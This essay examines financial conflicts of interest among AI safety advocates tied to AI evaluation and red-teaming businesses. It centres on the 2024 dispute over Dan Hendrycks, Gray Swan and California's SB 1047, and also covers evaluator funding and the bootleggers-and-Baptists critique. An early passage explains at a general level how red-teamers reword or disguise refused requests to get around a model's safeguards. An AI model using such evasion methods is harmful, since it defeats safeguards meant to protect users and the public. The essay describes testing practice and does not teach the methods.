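# Financial stakes of safety advocates in AI evaluation and red-teaming businesses

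## AI evaluation as a business, and what counts as a conflict of interest

Some people who advocate laws requiring AI companies to have their models tested also own, work for or advise organisations that do the testing. If such a law passes, those organisations can expect more customers. In the best-known dispute, in 2024, critics attacked Dan Hendrycks, director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, for co-founding the AI testing company Gray Swan while the center's lobbying arm co-sponsored a California safety bill, SB 1047.

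AI evaluation is a young business. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, estimated that the specialised workforce numbers a few hundred people, most of them in a handful of non-profits and government institutes. Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that test, certify or insure AI systems, so its case for more auditing comes partly from people who would do the auditing. Demand has grown since. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, described evaluators as a new class of professionals that policymakers increasingly turn to, and reported that California's governor had just signed laws on standards for them and a public registry. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, found evaluators competing to become the recognised outside testers, while large contractors such as Booz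 Allen already evaluate AI systems for clients.

### Evaluation, red-teaming and audit

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how well its safeguards work. An evaluator is a commercial or non-profit organisation that tests models it did not build, and the developer is the company that trains the model.

To test whether a model could help someone make or use a biological weapon, for example, specialists first decide which knowledge and skills normally stand between an untrained person and serious harm. They write questions or tasks as proxies for those obstacles, give them to the model and compare its score with that of human experts. Evaluators often want a version of the model without its usual refusals, because a refusal reveals little about what the model knows. The hard part is making sure the test measures the right thing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry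 body of large AI developers, gives the example of a test of pathogen knowledge that may measure general microbiology rather than the ability to build a weapon.

Red-teaming means trying to make a model break its rules. Testers usually leave the model's safeguards on and look for ways around them, such as rewording or disguising a request the model should refuse. They work without a fixed list of questions, so the result depends heavily on their skill, and a failed attack shows only that these testers did not get through in the time they had. Red-teaming is one way to evaluate safeguards, and the terms "red-teaming" and "evaluation" overlap in practice. The distinction is still useful in biology, where a capability evaluation can show that a model contains enough knowledge to be dangerous, and red-teaming can show whether a malicious user could extract it.

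In an audit, an outsider checks whether the company developing a model did what a law, a standard or its own policy requires. Suppose a developer has promised to test every new model for biological risk, and to hold back any model above a set threshold until it has added safeguards. The auditor would ask for the test records, confirm that the safeguards described in public are running in the product, and interview the staff who approved the release. This requires far more access to private information than most evaluators get. Brundage and colleagues judged that full audits of this kind did not yet exist for leading developers at the end of 2025.

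These differences affect who gains from which law. A mandate, meaning a legal requirement that developers have their models or practices tested or audited, may call for an audit without mentioning red-teaming. Auditors would then benefit first, and Brundage and colleagues say these could include law firms and accounting firms. But they also want adversarial testing to be central to any audit that covers misuse, and they expect lead auditors to subcontract specialist work. So a red-teaming company could gain a good deal from an audit law, though how much depends on what auditors decide to buy.

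### Who pays evaluators

Most evaluators rely on a mix of philanthropy and payments from developers, according to Brundage and colleagues. Developers negotiate each contract for paid work separately, usually in confidence, and its terms determine what the evaluator may see and publish. Some of this work is closer to consultancy than to scrutiny. The Frontier Model Forum describes engagements in which outsiders supplement the developer's staff because the developer lacks specialist expertise or needs more people during a busy period.

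Governments buy evaluations too. The EU AI Act Newsletter's *AI Office Tender* described a €9,080,000 tender planned by the European Commission's AI Office, which helps enforce the EU's AI Act. One of its six lots covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A consortium led by FAR.AI, a non-profit that does safety research and red-teaming, won that lot, as FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. FAR.AI's partner SecureBio (2026), a biosecurity non-profit, will supply and develop the biological tests over three years. SecureBio called this its second major government contract for such work, after one from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

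FAR.AI also draws on several funding sources at once. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), it reported more than $30 million in funding commitments for 2025, with Schmidt Sciences and Coefficient Giving among the principal donors. Under its former name, Open Philanthropy, Coefficient Giving recommended a grant of $2,178,700 to another evaluator, Apollo Research (Open Philanthropy, *Apollo Research general support*).

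Apollo has since moved on to venture capital. In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal commitment to a stated public purpose. One reason it gave was that demand for its evaluations was growing fast and a non-profit would struggle to meet it. It raised a first round of investment, started a separate team to build monitoring products, and wrote that it would "actively intend to build out and shape" the market for AI safety. Venture investors need that market to grow, whereas grant-makers do not. Eight months later, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that outside testing means little without evaluators who have continuing access inside the developer, on a par with employees. The same post disclosed that Apollo had taken steps towards becoming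 such an evaluator, so readers can see the company's interest in the argument, which they cannot do in many policy debates.

Evaluators can also receive payment in kind. METR, a non-profit evaluator, takes no money from AI companies, but developers give it large amounts of free model use, which it would otherwise have to buy or do without. Its funding comes from donations, with the UK's AI Security Institute among its supporters, and a small contract with the European AI Office. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, cited the free access as one reason METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". When she wrote this, METR was also willing to accept gifts from individual employees of AI companies, within limits. It now refuses any donation made or directed by employees of leading AI companies.

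### What a conflict of interest is

A widely used definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine, where doctors and researchers have long had financial ties to drug companies. In 2009, a committee of the Institute of Medicine, then the health arm of the US National Academies, set it out in *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*. The committee defined it as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's professional judgement or actions concerning a primary interest. The primary interest is whatever the professional role exists to serve, such as the welfare of patients or the integrity of research. Secondary interests include money, career advancement, recognition, and favours to friends and family.

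The committee drew on the political philosopher Dennis Thompson's article *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (1993), whose definition has the same two parts but links them slightly differently. Thompson described conditions in which judgement "tends to be" unduly influenced. The committee required only a risk of undue influence, which is easier to establish because nobody has to show that people in that position usually go wrong. Both accounts treat the secondary interest as ordinarily legitimate. Rules focus on money because it is easier to measure and compare than ambition or friendship, not because it corrupts more.

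An AI evaluator's primary interest is fairly clearly to measure accurately and report honestly. For a scientist who advises a legislature, it is just as clearly to give a fair account of the danger and of what would reduce it. A hired lobbyist is a harder case, since everyone knows that a lobbyist argues for a client, but a non-profit that presents itself as speaking for public safety invites the kind of trust that the definition is meant to protect. Non-financial interests also matter. Curi reported complaints about evaluators' personal ties to developers and their closeness to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long-standing concern about AI catastrophe.

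Some conflicts fall outside the definition of a conflict of interest. An evaluator who finds a weakness in a model's biological safeguards may feel obliged both to publish the finding and to keep it from people who would exploit it. The committee would call this a conflict of obligation, because either duty could reasonably take priority.

People often sort conflicts of interest into actual, potential and apparent ones. A biologist who owns shares in a testing company has only a potential conflict while she works solely on hospital infections. The conflict becomes actual when a legislator asks her whether the law should require testing. If she has sold the shares but the company's website still lists her as an owner, the conflict is apparent, because a reasonable outsider would think she has one, whether or not the situation affects her judgement.

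The National Academies committee disliked the distinction between "actual" and "perceived" conflicts of interest. It suggests that a conflict becomes real only when someone puts money before duty, but the committee argued that by then the problem is mainly something like scientific misconduct. The committee also worried that a loose standard for judging appearances would let uninformed or hostile observers cast suspicion on proper conduct. That seems right, so a "reasonable" outsider has to know the relevant facts.

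Having a conflict is therefore not misconduct. *Conflicts of Interest (COI)*, a teaching text from the Office of Research Integrity, says that the conflict lies in the situation, not in anyone's behaviour, and is not intrinsically bad. People accused of a conflict commonly reply that money would never sway them. The committee answers that outsiders can seldom establish a motive, and that trying to do so would be slow and intrusive. Asking to be judged on one's conclusions rather than one's finances doesn't help much either, because many of the people affected cannot judge the conclusions, and experts who can may do so only after the damage is done.

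Biological misuse is an acute example. Developers withhold details of how they think an attack might work because publishing them could help an attacker. A legislator who hears that a model is dangerous, or that it is safe, has few ways to check and must rely on the speaker. Still, a financial stake is not evidence that the speaker is wrong, and someone with shares in a testing company may be right that models need testing.

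### Kinds of stake

Conflicts of interest vary in severity. The National Academies committee judges the likelihood of undue influence by the value of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and how much discretion the person has. It judges the potential harm by what is at risk, how many people the decision affects, and to whom the decision-maker must answer.

Equity, meaning ownership of shares, scores high on value. The committee's example is a stake in a small biotechnology company, which a single clinical trial can make very valuable or worthless. A young testing company is similar if much of its future market depends on a bill. The size of a salary is more certain, but a salary ties a person's livelihood to the organisation's survival, even at a non-profit.

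An unpaid adviser still has a relationship with the company. The committee regarded service on a company's scientific advisory board as more likely to affect judgement than a fee for one talk, because the relationship is ongoing. An unpaid adviser who holds shares or options also has a financial stake in the company. A seat on the board of directors creates a stronger tie, since a director normally owes the company a duty of loyalty. Apollo Research has tried to loosen that tie by reserving certain seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and have a mandate to put the mission first. The first of these seats went to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his public warnings about advanced AI.

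The committee worries less about grants, which usually go to an institution, than about money that raises one person's income. Long-term funding, though, has more potential for influence than a single award. The hope of future work is the hardest stake to manage because there may be nothing yet to disclose. Brundage and colleagues recommend that an auditor's fee never depend on the findings, but they concede that this is not enough, because the auditor may still suspect that the next contract depends on them.

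The committee's test also separates advocates from evaluators. An advocate can influence a whole industry through a statute, but argues in public, against opponents, before legislators who can reject the proposal. An evaluator may affect only one product, but makes dozens of unseen choices about which tasks to set, how hard to push the model and what counts as a worrying score.

### Two directions of bias

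A financial stake in testing can bias people towards exaggerating risks. If lawmakers and customers believe that AI models could soon help someone cause an epidemic, they will want more tests, and the people who sell tests will earn more. Someone could exaggerate without lying, by giving more attention to alarming results than to dull ones, or by preferring the remedy their own company provides. Government contracts and grants for work on a particular threat can create the same bias, since the funding may end if the threat turns out to be small.

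Evaluators also have the opposite incentive, to understate what they find. A developer that dislikes an evaluator's findings can hire someone else next time or withhold its next model. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may face implicit pressure to avoid findings that could jeopardize their access, and to soften critical conclusions. Free access creates this pressure even when the evaluator isn't paid. Brundage and colleagues also point to financial auditing before the 2008 crisis, when auditors competed for contracts from the companies they examined and audits could become rubber-stamping.

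The same evaluation company may gain both when the public thinks AI models in general are dangerous and when a paying client's model looks safe. These pressures do not cancel out, because an exaggerated warning to a legislature does not correct a lenient report to a customer.

Mandatory testing would increase the reward for having argued that the danger is great, but it would also weaken a developer's threat to forgo testing. Brundage and colleagues list mandatory audits among the safeguards that partly relieve such pressure in other industries. However, the evaluator would still have a client to please if the developer chose which evaluator to hire.

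## The 2024 dispute over Dan Hendrycks, Gray Swan and California's SB 1047

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against mass-casualty harms and to hire outside auditors. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. Dan Hendrycks campaigned for it while he held a stake in Gray Swan, a company he had co-founded to sell AI security products. Gray Swan launched publicly on 16 July 2024, and critics pointed out the overlap within a day. On 25 July the company announced that Hendrycks was giving up his stake.

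### How the Action Fund came to sponsor the bill

In California, the legislator who carries a bill is its author, and the outside groups that help draft and promote it are its sponsors. SB 1047 had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of Hendrycks's non-profit; Economic Security California Action; and Encode Justice, a youth organisation.

Wiener traced the work back to early 2023 at a hearing transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024). He said his office had held hundreds of conversations with people in AI, academia and policy, and had published a detailed outline of the bill in September 2023. *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA’s AI Bill* (Gorrell, 2024) quotes a May 2024 podcast in which Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, described the fund's role. Calvin said policymakers, including Wiener,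 had been sending inquiries to the Center for AI Safety. The center is a charity, and US tax law limits its lobbying, so it set up the Action Fund partly to do "more direct policy work". Calvin said Wiener also asked the sponsors to help him flesh out his outline.

Gorrell's article in Pirate Wires, an online outlet that covers technology and politics, is the fullest published version of the charge against Hendrycks. One of its two editor's notes concerns this history. Calvin told the editors that the center created the fund after Wiener "approached us about being a co-sponsor". The editors then revised the article to say that Wiener contacted the center, the center set up the fund, and Wiener approached the fund about co-sponsoring. In Calvin's account, unlike in the revised article, the request to co-sponsor came before the fund existed. In both, Wiener approached the center before it had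 a lobbying arm.

Sources disagree about how much of the bill the Action Fund wrote. Pirate Wires claimed that the fund wrote it "in all but name". Calvin said on the podcast that the sponsors gave technical advice and that Wiener and his staff had the final say on everything in it. Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, credited Hendrycks with "a big role" in the drafting. The bill also changed a great deal after its introduction. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) lists ten amended versions between March and August 2024, and legislative committees and AI companies contributed to several of them. The claim that the Action Fund wrote the whole bill is therefore an inference, although its influence on the early text is well documented.

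Hendrycks supported the bill openly. Soon after it was introduced, he posted a long defence of it on X, with a link to a page, paid for by the Action Fund, that urged readers to contact their legislators. Six weeks before the dispute, Semafor's *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts* (2024) named him as one of the bill's chief backers and noted that he was also safety adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

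### Biological weapons and other critical harms

The bill centered on "critical harms". In the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the first kind is mass casualties from a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon that someone made or used with material help from a model. The bill did not define mass casualties. Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and crimes committed by a model acting with little human oversight, would have counted if they caused either mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill set no dollar threshold for biological weapons, but a catch-all clause covered other grave harms of comparable severity.

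How the bill applied to biological weapons depended in large part on an exception for information available elsewhere. Until June 2024 the bill covered only harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a powerful model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection objected in its analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), that this test might exclude a robot's stabbing spree, since the robot's maker could just as easily have used a knife. The committee replaced the test with an exception for publicly accessible information. The final version narrowed this to information that an ordinary person could reasonably find without a model covered by the bill. Applying that exception to a biological weapon would require a demanding evaluation that compares what a model provides with what such a person could find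 alone.

The bill would have applied to few developers. It covered a new model only if training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. The committee estimated that the most advanced models at the time had used about a tenth as many operations. Developers who modified a covered model heavily enough would also have had to comply.

A developer within the bill's scope had to write a safety and security protocol before training began, including a procedure for testing whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also had to be able to shut the model down. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. The developer could do all this testing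 with its own staff and tools, and did not have to buy an evaluation.

### How audits became compulsory

For its first four months, the bill required developers to use outside auditors only "as appropriate". It also directed a proposed state office, the Frontier Model Division, to set up an optional accreditation scheme for auditors.

The privacy committee changed this on 18 June 2024. Under its amendments, a developer would need a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model from 1 January 2028. The Division would accredit auditors for three years at a time, under standards it wrote. The transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024) shows that Wiener accepted the amendments at the hearing. Calvin gave the same account of the auditor rules' origin in an August episode of The Cognitive Revolution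 podcast, *Final Analysis on CA’s AI Bill SB 1047*.

The audit mandate, the clause that most suggested the bill would create a market for Hendrycks's company, came from a legislative committee. This weakens the suggestion that his organisation wrote such a market into the bill, but doesn't rule it out. The committee did not record who had proposed the mandate, and sponsors often talk to committee staff. The Action Fund also continued to sponsor the bill with the mandate in it.

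The earlier text also required developers to test their models with modifications "performed by third-party experts intending to demonstrate" dangerous abilities. This would have given outside specialists a part in the testing itself, which is closer to an evaluator's work than an audit is. The committee removed the phrase in the same round of amendments that made audits compulsory.

Wiener brought Chris Painter, policy director of the AI evaluator METR, to the June hearing to answer technical questions. METR, unlike Gray Swan, was a non-profit, and nobody involved in the July dispute seems to have emphasized its presence at the hearing.

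### The launch and the accusation

The Assembly Judiciary Committee heard the bill on 2 July 2024, and Pirate Wires reported that Hendrycks testified in its favour. The committee allowed each side two main witnesses, who had about two minutes each. Pirate Wires did not report whether Hendrycks mentioned Gray Swan, which had not yet announced itself publicly.

Gray Swan launched two weeks later with Shade, a tool that attacks AI models to find their weaknesses, and Cygnet, a language model designed to resist such attacks. People on X quickly accused Hendrycks of a conflict of interest, and he replied on Wednesday 17 July. Pirate Wires published its article, which quoted his replies, that Friday. It dates one copy 19 July 2024 and another 19 June, but the June date must be a mistake because the article describes the testimony of 2 July.

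The article's main charge was that Hendrycks could profit from a market that his organisation had helped to create. It also made a more ambitious charge, that if Gray Swan's tests became the accepted way to show that a model was safe, the company would have "enormous power over the sector", because it would both set the standards and supply the means of enforcing them.

Hendrycks answered that the bill did require external audits, but mostly of the kind an accounting firm such as PwC performs. Such an auditor would ask "did you actually do the stuff you said you did", rather than "was your testing good enough?" In another reply he wrote that Gray Swan did not intend to offer the audits the bill required. He said he was an adviser and took no part in any such efforts at Gray Swan or anywhere else.

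Pirate Wires called these replies "unclear at best, disingenuous at worst". It argued that PwC could check a developer's testing only if there was test data, which a tool like Shade could produce. Gray Swan could therefore profit from the bill without auditing anybody, by selling developers a testing tool to include in the safety protocols the bill required. The article also complained that Hendrycks had ruled out only an intention or a plan, which left the company free to change course later.

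The other editor's note corrects the article's original claim that the Frontier Model Division could designate auditors, which implied that a new state office might steer work to favoured firms. The correction is a little puzzling, because the June amendments had the Division accredit auditors. The 3 July version may have dropped accreditation, or the editors may have meant that approving a pool of auditors is different from assigning one to a developer.

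### Whether the bill would have brought Gray Swan business

Hendrycks and Pirate Wires agreed that the bill required outside audits. They disagreed about where the money would go.

Hendrycks's distinction between the two kinds of audit is real but fits the bill only loosely. Under the June amendments, the auditor had to certify that the developer had met its duties under the bill's main section, including the duty to identify tests "sufficient to provide reasonable assurance" that the model posed no unreasonable risk. An auditor could hardly certify this just by confirming that the tests had taken place, and would at some point have to judge whether they were good enough. Hendrycks said the audits would mostly not address that question. His description is defensible as a matter of emphasis, since he said "more" one type than the other, but it made the audits sound narrower than the bill's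 text did.

Even if Hendrycks was entirely right about the audits, Pirate Wires' reply would still hold, because it depends on the bill's testing requirements, which would have forced developers to produce evidence about their models regardless of what the auditor did with it. Gray Swan sold a product that produces roughly that kind of evidence.

Hendrycks would profit only if several more things happened, and Pirate Wires offered no evidence for them. It named no developer that planned to buy Shade to comply with the bill. The few companies rich enough to train a $100 million model could build their own tools or choose another supplier. The charge about setting standards for the whole industry is weaker still. Under the bill, developers had to consider guidance from government bodies and reputable standard-setting organisations, and no company's methods had a special status. Gray Swan might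 have become influential by making the best tests, but it could have done that without SB 1047.

The article made a stronger case about Hendrycks's title. He had described himself as an adviser, while Gray Swan's website listed him as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor". Both descriptions were true, and he quite possibly had no part in running the company. But he had left out "co-founder", which mattered to his critics because readers would expect a co-founder to own shares, whereas an adviser may have nothing to gain from a company's growth.

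Pirate Wires also reported, correctly, that Gray Swan had won a contract worth about £129,000 from the UK government for work on "robust safeguards and offensive cyber capability measurement". It argued that the contract put the company close to regulators and in a good position to sponsor similar legislation in Britain, though the claim about legislation was speculation. If anything, the contract helps Gray Swan's case a little, since it shows the company could find a paying customer for safety testing before any such law existed.

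Hendrycks had a conflict of interest under the National Academies committee's definition, because he was asking legislators to trust his account of a danger while he held a stake in a company that might sell part of the remedy. The definition doesn't require proof that money affected what he said about the bill, and none of the evidence here shows that it did. The likely gain was indirect, and nobody outside the company could say how large it was.

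### Gray Swan's statement and the divestment

On 25 July Gray Swan (2024) published a statement on SB 1047 and the company's founding team. The company took no position on the bill. It said that it was not, and would not become, "an AI compliance auditing company", that it would not design products to satisfy the bill's auditing requirements, and that its business model did not depend on the bill. It added that its products were for AI developers of every size, whereas the bill concerned only the largest.

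Gray Swan added that Hendrycks had decided to divest his entire financial stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict". He would stay on as an unpaid adviser without equity. Hendrycks also announced the decision on X. Gray Swan conceded only an apparent conflict, and in the rest of the statement it denied that there was a real one.

The denial addresses audits more fully than the argument about test data. Even if a company doesn't design a product for compliance, customers can buy it and use the results to comply. The claim that the business model was independent of the bill is relevant here, but Gray Swan gave no sales figures or customer list to support it. The company had launched nine days earlier and may have had little evidence to offer.

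Gray Swan's statement also did not give the size or value of Hendrycks's stake, which an outsider would need to judge how serious the conflict had been. The Astral Codex Ten post *SB 1047 our side of the story*, which relied largely on anonymous supporters of the bill, later put the equity he gave away at about $20 million. The company announced a decision to divest, not a completed transfer, and did not explain when he would dispose of the shares or whether he would sell them, give them away or hand them back. Divesting would not by itself settle whether he could remain an adviser and be free of the conflict.

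### The final audit clause and the veto

Hendrycks kept campaigning for the bill after he gave up his stake, and its audit clause changed further. A large set of amendments in August, many of them suggested by the AI developer Anthropic, removed the proposed Frontier Model Division and lowered the standard for developers from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". *Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger thezvi, also listed new regulations for auditors and civil penalties for those who misrepresented their findings.

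The final text required annual audits from 1 January 2026, two years earlier than the privacy committee had proposed. A developer would hire an outside auditor and give it access to unredacted documents. The auditor would assess in detail what the developer had done to comply, identify any failures, and examine the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had real authority. The developer would publish a redacted report, and the state's attorney general could ask for the full version.

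This was still mainly an audit of compliance, as Hendrycks had said in July. But the audited duties now included taking "reasonable care" to test for critical harms, so an auditor would again have needed some view on whether the tests were adequate. Accounting firms generally lack the expertise to judge this for biological weapons, and they might well have hired specialists.

SB 1047 called for an "independent audit" but did not define what made an auditor independent. It left that to a state agency, which had to issue binding rules on the "integrity, independence, efficiency, and effectiveness" of audits by 1 January 2027. The first year of audits could therefore have taken place before the rules existed. Calvin said on The Cognitive Revolution that developers could pick their own auditor, and that the rules were meant to prevent a race to the bottom. The bill itself did not bar an auditor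 from selling other services to the same developer, or exclude auditors who had helped write the law.

The bill would have barred members of a new Board of Frontier Models, which would approve the auditing rules, from holding a financial interest in any entity that the board regulated. No comparable rule applied to the people who lobbied for the bill. Someone in Hendrycks's position in early July might have been unable to serve on the board, depending on whether a company like Gray Swan counted as regulated.

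The Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August 2024, and the Senate approved the final version the next day. In a California State Senate press release on the floor vote, Calvin and Hendrycks praised the result, which Hendrycks called "a landmark moment for AI safety".

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but objected that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones the bill targeted, or more so, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Because of the veto, no developer had to hire an auditor under SB 1047, and whether Gray Swan would have gained from the bill was never tested.

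## The charge that safety advocates create demand for their own products

Critics could bring the charge they brought against Hendrycks against anyone who campaigns for an AI testing law while owning part of a company that tests AI. At its best, the charge accuses nobody of lying. It rests on four premises:

- The advocate has a stake in a company.
- The proposed rule would raise demand for what the company sells.
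- The advocate helped to shape the rule.
- Such a stake biases the advocate's judgement, or at least gives other people good reason to discount it.

If all this is true, legislators should give the advocate's account of the danger less weight than a disinterested expert's, and examine the rule more closely.

The stake and the help with drafting are matters of fact, but outsiders may struggle to establish them, because private companies rarely publish who owns how much and bills name their sponsors but often not who wrote a particular clause. The effect on demand is a forecast, because a bill's text sets out what developers must do but not whom they will pay to do it. Pirate Wires suggested that developers and regulators might both find Gray Swan an attractive partner because its co-founder had helped to draft the law. That is possible, but a developer that wanted its audit to look credible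 might have avoided the company for the same reason.

The most contested premise is that money changes what experts conclude, which is an empirical question. Critics can also make an argument that needs less proof, which is that listeners should discount what someone with a financial stake says even when nobody knows whether the money had any effect.

Discounting a warning means treating it as weaker evidence, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an expert with no stake would warn of a danger nine times in ten if it were real and one time in ten if it were not. A legislator who starts out thinking the danger has a 10% chance of being real should raise that to 50% after hearing her warning. If an expert with shares in a testing company would also warn nine times in ten if the danger were real, but five times in ten if it were not, his warning should raise the legislator's estimate from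 10% to only about 17%.

The critics' charge is hard to quantify because nobody knows how often people with shares in testing companies would raise a false alarm. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, who objected to the blog's description of Hendrycks's critics as trolls, argued from general experience of politics that too many people who push for a policy turn out to have a vested interest in it. That is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show how often such people raise false alarms. An advocate's financial interest should also count less against their claims when they offer evidence that others can check, since less then depends on the advocate's word.

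### Bootleggers and Baptists

Critics of AI regulation often borrow a model from the economist Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Yandle joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a US government body, in 1976 to review proposed regulations. He expected to teach regulators some economics, but many of them already knew it, and some of the companies they regulated feared he would get rid of costly rules.

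Yandle illustrated this with laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported the laws because their legal competitors had to close for the day. Regulators were content because the laws were easy to administer.

Yandle developed the model further in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), arguing that lasting social regulation needs both groups. Baptists give politicians a respectable public reason to act, and bootleggers spend some of their expected profits on politics. The two groups often want different details. Baptists might support a ban on Sunday drinking, but bootleggers would not, because they want less competition rather than less drinking. One of Yandle's examples is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required new coal-fired power plants to install expensive scrubbers even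 if they burned clean coal. Environmental groups mostly welcomed this, and so did producers of dirty coal.

An AI testing company fits the model imperfectly, because it would profit from a law that sends it customers, while bootleggers profit from a law that closes their competitors. The closest match in Yandle's work is a company with a patent on a pollution-control technology, which would prefer a rule requiring that technology to a pollution limit that everyone can meet in their own way. So a sceptic should check whether an AI bill requires a method that only a few companies can supply. SB 1047 did not require one, since it let developers choose their own tests and auditors.

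The model also assigns belief and profit to different groups, while the charge against Hendrycks concerns one person with both. Yandle came closer to this case in 1999, when he wrote about bootleggers who "show up in Baptist costumes". His example was American corn growers who faced the loss of a subsidy for ethanol, a fuel made from corn, and began to advertise ethanol's climate benefits. The growers had the financial interest before they took up the cause. For an advocate who worried about AI before founding a company, the order is reversed, so it is less natural to explain the concern as a costume.

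The model also does not show that a regulation is bad. The bootleggers' profits had no bearing on whether Sunday drinking did harm. A later review of the theory, *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), called the phenomenon universal. If it is, good rules have bootleggers too, and a legislator who finds one still cannot tell whether the rule is good or bad.

### Andreessen and the people "paid to be doomers"

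In June 2023, Marc Andreessen, a founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, applied the "bootleggers and Baptists" model to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World*. Andreessen (2023) describes the Baptists as people who sincerely believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, and the bootleggers as chief executives of AI companies, who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and free, open-source models. He thinks bootleggers usually win. His example is the US banking reform of 2010, which was supposed to deal with banks that were "too big to fail" but, he says, left the same banks much larger.

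Andreessen then writes that "a cynic would suggest" some of the Baptists are also bootleggers, namely those paid by universities, think tanks, activist groups or media outlets to attack AI. Later in the essay he makes the claim himself, writing that AI safety experts, AI ethicists and AI risk researchers "are paid to be doomers, and their statements should be processed appropriately".

This stretches the model a long way. Andreessen defined bootleggers as people who stand to profit when new restrictions insulate them from competitors. A salaried university researcher gets no such protection and usually earns the same whether or not a law passes. She may benefit from continued public worry about AI, which keeps her field funded, but her interest is weaker and vaguer than that of a shareholder in a company that sells what the law requires. The wider definition would also cover many people whose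 job is to study a hazard. In hostile notes on a copy of Andreessen's essay, the writer Alan Jacobs pointed out that one of its supposed examples of paid attacks was a Stanford project that had found many benefits of AI along with some causes for concern.

Andreessen concedes that questioning people's motives is not enough and that their arguments deserve an answer on the merits. His own motives can be questioned too. The technology blog Disconnect replied that optimism about AI would also raise the value of AI companies, which would benefit an investor like him. Fortune (2023) reported that he repeated the bootlegger analogy in an interview with one of his partners, on a podcast their firm sponsored.

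### Grants, salaries and status

Most later versions of the charge do not concern shares. In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". According to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to its development. She traced much of their money to a few donors connected with effective altruism, who she estimated had spent more than $1 billion on studying or reducing existential risk from AI. She concluded that the groups were "not a grassroots movement".

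Weiss-Blatt's figure is the most concrete evidence in any of the later versions of the charge, and it supports the valid point that many apparently separate organisations depend on the same few people. It does not show that the donors or the recipients would profit from a testing law. The spending covered technical research as well as advocacy, and some of Open Philanthropy's grants paid for safety research at OpenAI and Anthropic.

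Sacks's further claim, that the money had turned Americans against AI, is much weaker. He cited polling in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Many other differences between the two countries could explain that gap. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that people mostly worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the dangers these donors emphasize.

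The case against Hendrycks also mixed grants with equity. Pirate Wires noted that the Center for AI Safety had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy. The center is a non-profit, so nobody owns a share of it that they could sell. The money may still influence the center, which has a reason to keep its donor interested, and Hendrycks could not remove that influence by giving up his stake in Gray Swan.

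Other versions of the charge concern equity in the companies that build AI. Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking rules that would hold back smaller rivals, according to Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI*. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) rejects three popular explanations of why AI companies talk about catastrophe: to make their products sound powerful, to distract from present harms, and to win regulation that only large companies can survive. None of these applies easily to evaluators, because audits are income for evaluators but a cost for developers.

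In *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, Greenwood (2026) satirises the salaries of safety advocates. Greenwood imagines that, instead of paying aviation experts to study collisions between drones and airliners, society pays new graduates and eccentric bloggers "vast sums of money" to worry about superintelligent dogs that grow thumbs and fly drones. The underlying argument is that if funders hire people who already believe in an unlikely danger, the field will be full of believers, none of whom needs to have changed their mind for money. Showing that advocates are sincere would therefore answer Andreessen's argument but not this one.

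Karpf (2026) reaches a similar position in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*. He accepts that insiders who warn of disaster are sincere, but does not think their sincerity is a reason for others to believe them. He writes that nearly the whole AI safety community also belongs to the Rationalists, a social movement. If he is right, agreement among ten members of the movement is weaker evidence than agreement among ten strangers. This applies more to their shared predictions than to test results that people outside the movement can reproduce.

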